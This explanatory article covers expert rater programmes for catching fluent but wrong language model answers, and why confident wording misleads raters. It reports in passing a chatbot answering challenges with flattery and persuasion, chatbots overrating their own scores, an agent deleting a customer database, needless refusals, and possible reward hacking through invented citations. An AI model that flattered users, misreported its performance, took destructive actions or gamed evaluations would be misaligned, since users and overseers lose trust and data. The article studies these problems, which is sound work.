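# Expert rater programmes for evaluating fluent but incorrect language model outputs

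## Fluent but incorrect answers and the people who rate them

In an expert rater programme, people trained in a subject judge what a language model writes about it. Researchers and developers run such programmes because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce answers that are well written, confident and mostly right, but wrong at a point that matters. A fluent error is a wrong or misleading statement in an answer whose wording, structure and confidence give no sign of the mistake. Readers miss it and may act on it, so it tends to do more harm than an obvious mistake.

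Suppose that someone with osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, asks a chatbot how to take alendronate, a common drug for it. The chatbot returns this (invented) answer:

> Alendronate slows the breakdown of bone and lowers the risk of fractures. The usual dose for osteoporosis is one 70 mg tablet on the same day each week. Swallow the tablet whole with a full glass of plain water. Take it with breakfast, because food protects the stomach from irritation. Afterwards, stay upright for at least 30 minutes so the tablet does not damage the gullet.

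Only the fourth of the five sentences is wrong. Patients have to take alendronate on an empty stomach, at least half an hour before they eat, because food keeps almost all of the drug from reaching the blood. A patient who followed the answer would take a tablet every week and get almost no treatment. They would feel no pain, and the first sign of a problem might be a fracture years later.

The wrong sentence also sounds the most like common sense. People take ibuprofen with food for the same reason given here, so a careful reader who checks the answer against general knowledge will find support for the mistake. The true warning about the gullet makes the mistake more believable, because the two sentences look like parts of one precaution. A pharmacist would probably notice the error at the word "breakfast".

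### Visible errors, omissions and hallucinations

A visible error is one that an ordinary reader notices without checking, such as garbled text or a reply about some other topic. If the fourth sentence had claimed that food protects the railway, readers would have noticed the error without a pharmacist's help. Errors can be visible even in grammatical text. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, asked professional translators to score machine translations into English for fluency and believability (how likely the meaning seemed to be right) before they saw the originals. The two scores were closely correlated (0.94), but about 7% of the segments with above-average fluency still scored below average on believability. One of these segments was faultless English but read "we need a human body. we should eat it."

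An omission is harder to locate because there is no sentence to point to. If we correct the fourth sentence of the alendronate answer and delete the fifth, every remaining sentence is true, but the patient may go back to bed with a tablet lodged in the gullet. A rater who marks each sentence true or false will find nothing wrong. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a real answer about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main early test, from which most of the lessons came. The model's developer also noticed that something crucial was missing, but only the expert saw that the answer misrepresented the order of the tests as well. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*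 describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted.

Much of the literature calls these mistakes "hallucinations", a term with no settled meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, to summarisation, where researchers apply it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Many later authors use it for fluent text that is wrong about the world. Liu and colleagues propose a broad definition under which an output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference the evaluator has specified. On that definition, one sentence makes the whole alendronate answer a hallucination, just as it would if the sentence were absurd.

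Other uses of "hallucination" are narrower and depend on the model's confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reserves the word for cases in which a model confidently generates an untrue answer. Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, also counted a wrong answer that came with hesitation or an admission of ignorance as an error, not a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for this restriction and show that researchers seldom follow it. Of 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

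"Fluent error" overlaps with all of these uses but does not exactly match any of them. A model that faithfully repeats a mistake from its source document has not hallucinated in the sense used in summarisation, but it misleads the reader just as much. Conversely, a statement that is unsupported but true is not an error. A further reason Kim and colleagues use confidence as the test is that current models write fluently by default, so fluency does little to distinguish one output from another. Good writing therefore now gives raters little evidence that the content is right.

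### Raters and the uses of their judgements

A lay rater has no training in the subject of the answer, and is often a crowd worker hired online. An expert rater has training or professional experience in the subject. Whether someone is an expert depends on the question, so the pharmacist who catches the breakfast sentence is a lay rater when the next question is about inheritance tax. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose raters with about as much expertise as possible by having scientists judge answers about papers the scientists had written themselves. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite an overview of human evaluation of machine-written text, in which only 28% of the studies used domain experts. The third kind of judge, the model grader, is a language model that receives the question, the answer and usually some written criteria, and returns a score or a list of faults.

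Organisations put these judgements to three uses. The simplest is to score a model. Raters mark a sample of its answers, and the organisation compares the share with errors to that of other models or an earlier version. For *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators judged the answers of 17 models and agreed almost perfectly. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.94 and 0.98. But they had verified answers and supporting evidence to compare each response with, which makes the task close to matching. Agreement that high would be surprising where experts have to supply the correct answer from their own knowledge.

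Developers can also use raters' judgements to train the language model. Usually, raters choose the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If lay raters prefer the alendronate answer with the breakfast advice to a shorter one without it, because it seems more considerate, training will push the model towards more such advice. An error missed in evaluation distorts a score only once, but an error missed in judgements used for training can affect answers to questions that no rater has seen.

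The remaining use is to check an automatic grader, with human judgements as the standard. For example, *JuICE* (2026) tests how well model graders spot cultural errors. Two native speakers independently highlight passages they find culturally or linguistically wrong, explain each error and rate how critical it is. Each passage is then validated by the annotator who had not marked it, while passages flagged by a model go to both. Models can therefore propose errors that the annotators missed, but a passage enters the final dataset only if all its human validators agree that it is an error.

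### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a rater, human or automatic, finds errors. Recall is the share of errors that the rater flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are errors.

recall = errors flagged ÷ errors present

precision = errors flagged ÷ everything flagged

In this example, the alendronate answer is followed by a second answer of the same length, making ten sentences in total, with errors in sentences 4 and 9. Four raters might rate them as follows.

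| Rater | Sentences flagged | Recall | Precision | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0% | undefined | 8 of 10 |
| B | 4 | 50% | 100% | 9 of 10 |
| C | 4, 6, 7 | 50% | 33% | 7 of 10 |
| D | all ten | 100% | 20% | 2 of 10 |

Rater A found no errors but judged more sentences correctly than rater C, who caught the dangerous error. When most sentences are right, counting correct judgements favours raters who accept every sentence, so a programme that selects raters by this count will select the wrong ones.

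Rater D shows that neither recall nor precision is enough alone. Which deserves more weight depends on how the flags are used. If a second person reviews every flag, the programme should prioritise recall, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, whereas a missed error goes out with the answer. For a reference dataset, the unanimity rule in *JuICE* favours precision over recall, since one dissenting validator is enough to remove a real error. That is defensible when the aim is a set of errors that nobody disputes. Recall is also hard to measure in practice because its denominator is the number of errors present, which in real answers includes those that every rater missed. The number is known here only because the example is invented.

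### Origins in machine translation

The problem first appeared in machine translation, when neural systems began to replace statistical ones, which pieced translations together from stored phrases. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two on a German clause meaning "the police closed in on him". The statistical system had no translation for the verb and left it in German, a visible error, while the neural system wrote that police "stabbed" him. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, called a translation fluently inadequate if its fluency is above one threshold and its adequacy, the degree to which it preserves the meaning, is below another. Across 36 systems and six source languages, neural systems were consistently more prone to such errors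 than statistical ones, though even the worst produced them in fewer than 2% of segments. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, found a far higher rate when they trained systems on medical text and tested them on law, software, film subtitles and the Koran. There, 35% of the neural translations were inadequate yet at least partly fluent, compared with 4% of the statistical ones; on medical text the shares were 2% and 1%. The two results are compatible because Müller and colleagues chose test material very different from the training text and had one of the three judge the translations by eye, while Martindale and colleagues used an automatic measure that caught only drastic errors, such as a line about crows teaching their young that was translated as a remark about going to bed. Fluent but inadequate translations seem to be most common when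 the subject matter is unfamiliar to the system.

Researchers then tested how readers respond to such output. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed people a series of translations, each followed by a human version, and asked how far they trusted the system. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after a clumsy translation but hardly changed after a smooth one with the wrong meaning, even though participants had just seen the correct version. This was a pilot with 89 usable responses and a single misleading example, and nobody checked whether participants had understood the correction. In a larger experiment, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 museum visitors short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty. Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish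 noticed clumsy English but not wrong meaning, and those with none noticed neither, although English speakers in an earlier check had spotted the clumsy sentences. Only 36 visitors were in the most proficient group, so its result is the least secure. Still, a lay rater judging the alendronate answer is in much the same position as a visitor without Spanish, able to read the text but without the knowledge needed to check its content.

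### The stages of a programme

An organisation considering hiring experts first has to work out how much an unnoticed error would harm it, how far confident wording sways its current raters, and how many more errors specialists would catch. If hiring experts seems justified, it recruits them and tests their knowledge of the subject. It writes a rating form with a rubric (a list of criteria for marking an answer) and a severity scale for the harm an error could do. Raters then practise in calibration rounds, in which they judge the same items separately, compare results and revise the guidelines. Later, the organisation mixes in unannounced control items, for which the correct judgements are known, to check whether raters remain accurate. Coordinators measure how far the first-pass ratings, made before any review, agree beyond chance. When raters disagree on an item, another rater decides,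 a step called adjudication. Some undisputed items should also be reviewed, because two raters can agree and both be wrong. Model graders may take over part of the work once somebody has compared their judgements with those of the experts.

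## Why unnoticed errors cost more than obvious ones

An error in a chatbot's answer costs something even when the reader catches it, because the reader has to ask again or look up the right answer. For any class of errors, the total cost of those that readers catch and those that they act on is

total cost = number of errors × [(1 − m) × cost when caught + m × cost when acted on]

where m is the share of the errors that go unnoticed. The formula assumes that somebody acts on every unnoticed error, so it overstates the cost when people read answers out of curiosity and do nothing with them.

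Suppose that a company's staff receive 1,000 chatbot answers in a month. This table uses invented figures.

| | Visible errors | Fluent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 50 | 20 |
| Share unnoticed (m) | 5% | 60% |
| Cost when caught | $5 | $30 |
| Cost when acted on | $500 | $500 |
| Average cost per error | $29.75 | $312 |
| Total cost | about $1,490 | $6,240 |

A visible error takes little effort to catch because the reader sees a garbled reply and asks again. A fluent error takes longer, since someone has to look up the facts and may also have to argue with the chatbot. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more flattery and other persuasion the model's replies contained.

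Most of the difference between the totals comes from m, the share of errors that go unnoticed. The fluent errors cost 20 × ($30 + $470 × m), which equals the total for the visible errors when m is about 9%. The staff would have to catch about ten of every eleven fluent errors for the two classes to cost the same. If 60% go unnoticed, the 20 fluent errors cost as much as about 210 visible ones.

### The cost of checking every answer

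The formula leaves out the work of checking correct answers. To find visible errors, staff need to check only the answers that look wrong. Nothing marks a fluent error, so staff who want to catch them all have to check all 1,000 answers.

In the example, 12 of the 20 fluent errors go unnoticed, and catching one saves $470 (the $500 loss minus the $30 correction). A perfect check would save $5,640, or $5.64 per answer. If a pharmacist costs $60 an hour, spending six minutes on each answer costs $6, which is more than the check saves. A check that finds half of the missed errors saves $2.82 per answer. Axios similarly notes that double-checking can use up the time the tools were supposed to save. It also cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers fail to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors.

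Checking becomes harder to justify as models improve. With four fluent errors in 1,000 answers instead of 20, a perfect check saves only $1.13 per answer, so a sensible manager would check less. Doing so increases m, and Axios suggests that people may stop checking altogether once the answers are right often enough.

This can cancel the benefit of a better model if readers were careful before. If the number of fluent errors in the example falls from 20 to ten, the errors cost at most $5,000 even if readers miss all of them, which is still less than $6,240. But for staff who had been missing only 9%, the 20 errors cost about $1,450. If the better model led them to stop checking, its ten errors would cost $5,000, more than three times as much.

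### How often readers rely on wrong answers

The 60% in the example is a guess, and experiments on reliance come closest to measuring it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied the models and their readers separately. They first asked GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Crowd workers graded how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those grades did the same for Llama. When GPT-4o used a strong phrase in English, such as "I am 100% sure it is", its answer was wrong 11% of the time. The rate was 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. For the smaller Llama model, the rate ranged from 38% in English to 77% in German.

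The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants saw each question with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strong, they relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

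These percentages are the closest estimates of m. Rathi and colleagues multiply them by the error rates to estimate how often a confident answer is both wrong and relied on, which gives about 7.5% for GPT-4o in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. Participants in the experiment could not tell the two apart because they never saw the answers. Real readers do see them and will catch some errors, so 66% may be too high for m. It could instead be too low, because participants only had to say that they would look something up, which is easier than doing it.

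Two of the findings suggest that confident phrases are only part of the problem. Participants relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is...", even more than on confident ones, and models seldom express confidence or doubt unless asked. The alendronate answer in the previous section is plain in this way. Hedging also did less to discourage reliance in some languages. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

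In the first experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people recruited online read a question and a model's full explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which participants did not see.

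The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so uninformative scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. The models' own probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers who check only the answers they trust least would therefore find few more errors than if they picked answers at random.

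A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made readers less confident, and their judgements became more accurate when the researchers selected cases in which the phrase matched the model's own probability. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, so even when a well-placed hedge prompts people to check, they still need a way to find the right answer.

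Participants chose the same option as the model in 82% of their multiple-choice responses. That figure includes both right and wrong model answers, so it cannot be used to estimate m. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants had no training in the subjects. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so wrong answers were more common than in ordinary use.

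Asking the chatbot how sure it is does not solve the problem either. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and four chatbots predicted their scores on several tasks and estimated them again afterwards. People lowered their estimates after doing badly, but the chatbots tended not to. When identifying 20 hand-drawn sketches, Gemini predicted it would get about ten right, got fewer than one, and then estimated it had got 14.

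The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier or, in Cash's study, from a two-year data collection period. Newer models make fewer factual errors, which lowers the error count in the formula, but this does not mean that readers notice a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Why models guess

Models make fluent errors partly because of the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns them well, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the text once or not at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that we should expect errors on such facts even if the training text contains no mistakes.

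Their proof relates writing to sorting statements into true and false. A model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so we can use it to sort them by calling true anything above a certain probability. If nothing in the training text distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the model will sort them badly. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false statements when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts. In a simplified setting, they also show that this rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The results apply to models whose probabilities match how often things are true or occur in the text, and this stage of training tends to produce such models.

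Visible errors became rare first, partly because training removes mistakes that break a pattern, such as misspellings, but leaves false statements that fit the pattern.

Later training is supposed to correct these errors, for instance by teaching the model to say "I don't know". OpenAI argued in a 2025 paper, an earlier version of the same work, that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, and a developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. Of ten widely used benchmarks in the paper, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

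The proposed remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should abstain, whereas one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

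The effect on rankings can be large. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. Its older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. Applying the penalties to these percentages gives the following scores per 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
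|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that made almost three times as many errors scores higher. A penalty of a twentieth of a point per error would be enough to reverse the order. With a penalty of a full point, both models score below one that answers "I don't know" to everything, although neither had been told about any penalty.

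In a test of four more recent models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), Kalai and colleagues did tell the models how they would be scored. They tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a model using the method scored higher than the same model alone at every penalty. With no penalty, the method had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the penalty.

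The experiment supports the claim that scoring affects which methods look worth adopting. It involved no training under the new rules, so it cannot show how much errors would fall if developers changed their tests. Human raters can create the same incentive if they score a confident guess higher than an honest "I don't know".

### Objections and later tests

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that incentives are the root of the problem. They argue that a language model only continues text according to statistical associations between words and has no representation of what it does or does not know, so rewarding it for abstaining cannot teach it when to abstain. They propose an external system that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and blocks the answer if the check fails.

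Ackermann and Emanuilov's strongest claim, that a model has no means of withholding an answer, is hard to reconcile with a model that declined 52% of the questions on SimpleQA. "I don't know" is also text that a model can learn to produce. The claim that models have no information about their own reliability does not fit the results of Steyvers and colleagues either, since the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance. Ackermann and Emanuilov rely largely on their own earlier papers for evidence. An external checker can also only approve facts that its database covers. OpenAI's paper uses a similar system, which answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know", to show that such errors are avoidable in principle.

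A more limited objection is that models have some of this information but too little of it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published results on how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and found AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong. With an AUC of 0.71, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors to 5% of questions. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss would become negligible only at about 0.95. If Yona and colleagues are right, penalties can make a model abstain more often, but many of the answers it withholds will be correct. They recommend that models answer anyway and word each answer according to how sure they are, so that readers know which ones to check.

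Whether rewards cause these errors is still an open question. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested one prediction of the incentive account on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. If training rewards answers that look well sourced, then asking for citations should lead models that have been through the later stages of training to invent more of them. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 percentage points more in these models than in models that had only learned to predict text. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

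Naboulsi's second prediction, that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to invent a reference was strongest, failed. The increase that did appear could also have come from models following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The study used open models of moderate size, and one person supplied the labels used to validate its automatic judge.

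Naboulsi built an automatic judge that assessed only surface features of citations, without checking whether the cited sources existed. The judge chose the output of the fully trained models 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. A human rater who counts references without opening them would make the same choice.

### Losses on record

Courts and newspapers have documented some consequences of acting on fluent errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of a government contract worth about A$440,000 after an academic found that its report cited works that did not exist. According to Axios, a reporter who covered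 AI lost his job over AI-generated quotes in a story, and the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotes in a book about how AI reshapes reality.

The people in these cases were professionals writing in their own fields, so subject knowledge did not protect them when they failed to check. But the cases are a poor guide to the average loss. References and quotes are among the easiest claims to check, because anyone can search for them, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to do so. Spotting a wrong dose, or a chatbot's misreading of a real judgment, takes more knowledge. If nobody spots the error, no court or newspaper will record it, and people may put the loss down to bad luck.

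Naboulsi cites research that found false or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search a database of cases before they answer. Estimating the resulting losses would also require knowing how many lawyers used the answers without opening the cases.

### Whether fluent errors are the costliest kind

Axios treats convincing falsehoods as the real problem and obvious ones as easy to catch. If two errors would do the same harm, the one that readers miss more often costs more, provided that acting on an error costs more than catching it. Whether fluent errors as a class cost the most also depends on how many there are and how much harm each does. Suppose that each fluent error in the opening example cost $100 when acted on, instead of $500, perhaps because most of them were wrong dates in background material. The 20 fluent errors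 would then cost $1,440 in total, slightly less than the 50 visible ones.

Omissions may well cost more than fluent errors because the reader has no sentence to doubt. If 20 omissions had the same costs as the fluent errors in the example and 90% of them went unnoticed, they would cost $9,060.

A needless refusal, by contrast, is obvious, and its cost is the value of the answer that the user did not get. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, the cautious model avoids 200 errors over 1,000 questions but withholds 390 right answers, nearly two for every error avoided. If each error costs $312 on average, as the fluent errors did in the example, the caution is worthwhile only when a withheld answer costs the user less than $160. The loss will easily be below that if a search engine can settle the question, but it may not be if the user has no other source of advice.

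The formula works least well for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending payments. It assumes that catching an error prevents most of the harm. When an agent deletes a customer database, the staff may notice within a minute, but the data is already gone. One such action costing $10,000 would cost more than all 20 fluent errors in the example combined, even though the staff noticed it. Obvious and fluent errors can also overlap, since an agent may delete the database because it relied on a fluent error in an earlier step.

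The studies of reliance cannot show whether unnoticed errors do more harm than obvious ones. Rathi and colleagues recorded whether people said they would rely on an answer, and Steyvers and colleagues recorded how likely people thought it was to be right, but neither study tracked whether anyone was harmed as a result. A direct test would take a random sample of answers from ordinary use, have experts find errors of every kind, including omissions and refusals, and then trace what the users did and what harm followed. The tracing would be the most expensive step because some harm, like the fracture in the alendronate example, appears only years later.

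An organisation can estimate, at modest cost, how often its own readers miss fluent errors. It can place known errors in a sample of answers, count how many of them staff would have used, and correct them before anyone acts on them. The cost of acting on an error is harder to estimate, because past complaints and refunds reflect only the errors that somebody eventually found.

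## How confident wording misleads raters

Confident wording misleads many raters, even though their job is to look for mistakes, which ordinary readers of chatbot answers seldom do. The raters' misjudgements are then recorded as quality ratings, and developers may train the next model on them.

Suppose a lay rater has to mark factual errors in the alendronate answer and then score it out of 5. She reads it once and thinks it is good because it is clear, gives an exact dose and explains its advice. She knows nothing about the drug, so she judges the answer's accuracy by how knowledgeable it sounds. She looks up the dose, which is easy to search for, and finds that it is right. This seems to confirm her impression, so she doesn't check the advice about breakfast. She marks the answer as free of errors and gives it 5, partly because of its false explanation of how food protects the stomach.

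In this account, a rater forms an overall impression of the output, takes its confident wording as a sign that it is correct, stops checking early, and gives the incorrect output a high score. Researchers have tested some of these steps much more thoroughly than others.

### First impressions

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts, mostly written by language models, included news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. The researchers occasionally included a text that the same model had written for a different request. These misplaced texts were off topic but no more likely to state falsehoods or contradict themselves, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions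 in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of the whole answer before marking individual errors to match.

The result concerns bad impressions that create errors on paper. That good impressions hide real errors is a further inference, though a natural one.

Workers scored the misplaced text lower than the one beside it more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading, and carelessness does not explain the result. Attention checks like this one catch people who click without reading, but not attentive raters who lack the knowledge to judge the content.

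A separate group of workers scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps partly because raters missed some of them. Scoring this way rewards a model for guessing, as the benchmarks in the previous section do.

### The assertiveness experiment

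To test the effect of wording more directly, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the requests. One instruction was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if the model did not know the topic, and another was to respond with authority, as if it knew the topic very well. Two others were to use very simple or very complex language. One group of workers marked errors in the answers, another scored their quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

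Telling the model to sound certain may also change how many errors it makes, so the authors checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of answers that the raters and the authors each marked as containing a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Authors | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
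| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 |

The workers marked more than half as many errors as the authors did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The authors found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, while the workers found them less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. A company that used the workers' figures to choose between the two styles would pick the less accurate one.

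The workers' error rate hardly changed between simple and complex answers, so confident wording seems to mislead raters more than complex language does. The gap was also large when the model had no instruction, which fits the finding by Rathi and colleagues that people relied on plain openings even more than on confident ones.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. If the authors' 300 answers were spread evenly over the five styles, each of their percentages rests on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The authors knew what the experiment was testing, and they describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than the wording. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals, which the table leaves out, made up 24% of cautious answers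 and 3.5% of answers written without an instruction. A cleaner test would change only the phrasing and keep every claim the same.

Two other results bear on whether raters stop checking early. The workers marked repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the authors found it in 10.5%. The workers marked 2.6% as misstating something in the request, while the authors marked 19.3%. Raters can spot both faults by reading the request and the answer, without knowing the subject, so lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The workers were probably reading assertive answers less closely.

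The workers also read fast. They were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median worker made over £13 an hour. That works out to less than three minutes per pair, which left little time for searching. Nobody recorded when the workers stopped checking, so early stopping is a plausible explanation for the figures, but the experiment did not observe it.

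### Programmers who could run the code

Programmers can run an answer to see whether it works, a check that most raters lack. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested 12 people with programming experience, 11 of them students. The questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Participants saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from a human for each question, in the same format and random order. They rated both and chose the one they preferred. They could search the web and run code, but not look at Stack Overflow or put the question to ChatGPT.

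ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions wrongly. Participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time. When the researchers asked why they preferred wrong answers, participants mentioned that the answers were thorough and well expressed.

The study is small. Participants all used the full 20 minutes allowed and got through five questions on average, spending about two minutes on each answer. They made about 60 judgements of ChatGPT's answers, perhaps 37 of them on wrong answers, so the 39% represents around 15 misses. Their explanations suggest that the wording swayed them, but the study did not test the same wrong answers in clumsier prose, so it cannot show how many errors they would have caught in that case.

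Kabir and colleagues also checked 517 ChatGPT answers by hand and found incorrect information in 52%. The kinds of mistake matter more here than the rate, which is for GPT-3.5 and is no guide to current models. Wrong logic accounted for 48% of the code errors and syntax for only 2%. Syntax errors are visible because they usually stop a program from running. A program with wrong logic may run and give the wrong result, and a programmer with two minutes may take the fact that it runs as proof that it works.

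### Whether knowing the source helps

Raters in an evaluation programme usually know that a language model wrote what they are judging. A recent experiment with teachers suggests that this knowledge can make raters less suspicious.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. The researchers told some of them that a fellow teacher had given the score and others that an AI system had, and varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. Teachers could revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score was from an objective rating. They preregistered the experiment, which makes it harder to select a flattering result afterwards.

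The label made no distinguishable difference when the score was too lenient, but when the score was too harsh, the remaining distance was 22% larger under the AI label. For example, if teachers left a mark 10 points too low when they thought a colleague had given it, they would leave it about 12 points too low when they thought an AI had.

Teachers credited the harsh algorithm with more ability and responsibility, and these perceptions accounted for over half of the effect in the statistical analysis. That explanation is less certain than the effect because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the teachers' opinions of the algorithm. Monash Business School adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

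The experiment tests the effect of the label, not fluency. The flawed judgement was a score, which has no wording, and it concerned a student's work rather than a model's answer to a question. The experiment may be more relevant to raters who review a model grader's verdicts. If the same pattern holds for them, they will be less likely to correct needless fault-finding when they know it came from an AI, but the experiment did not test this.

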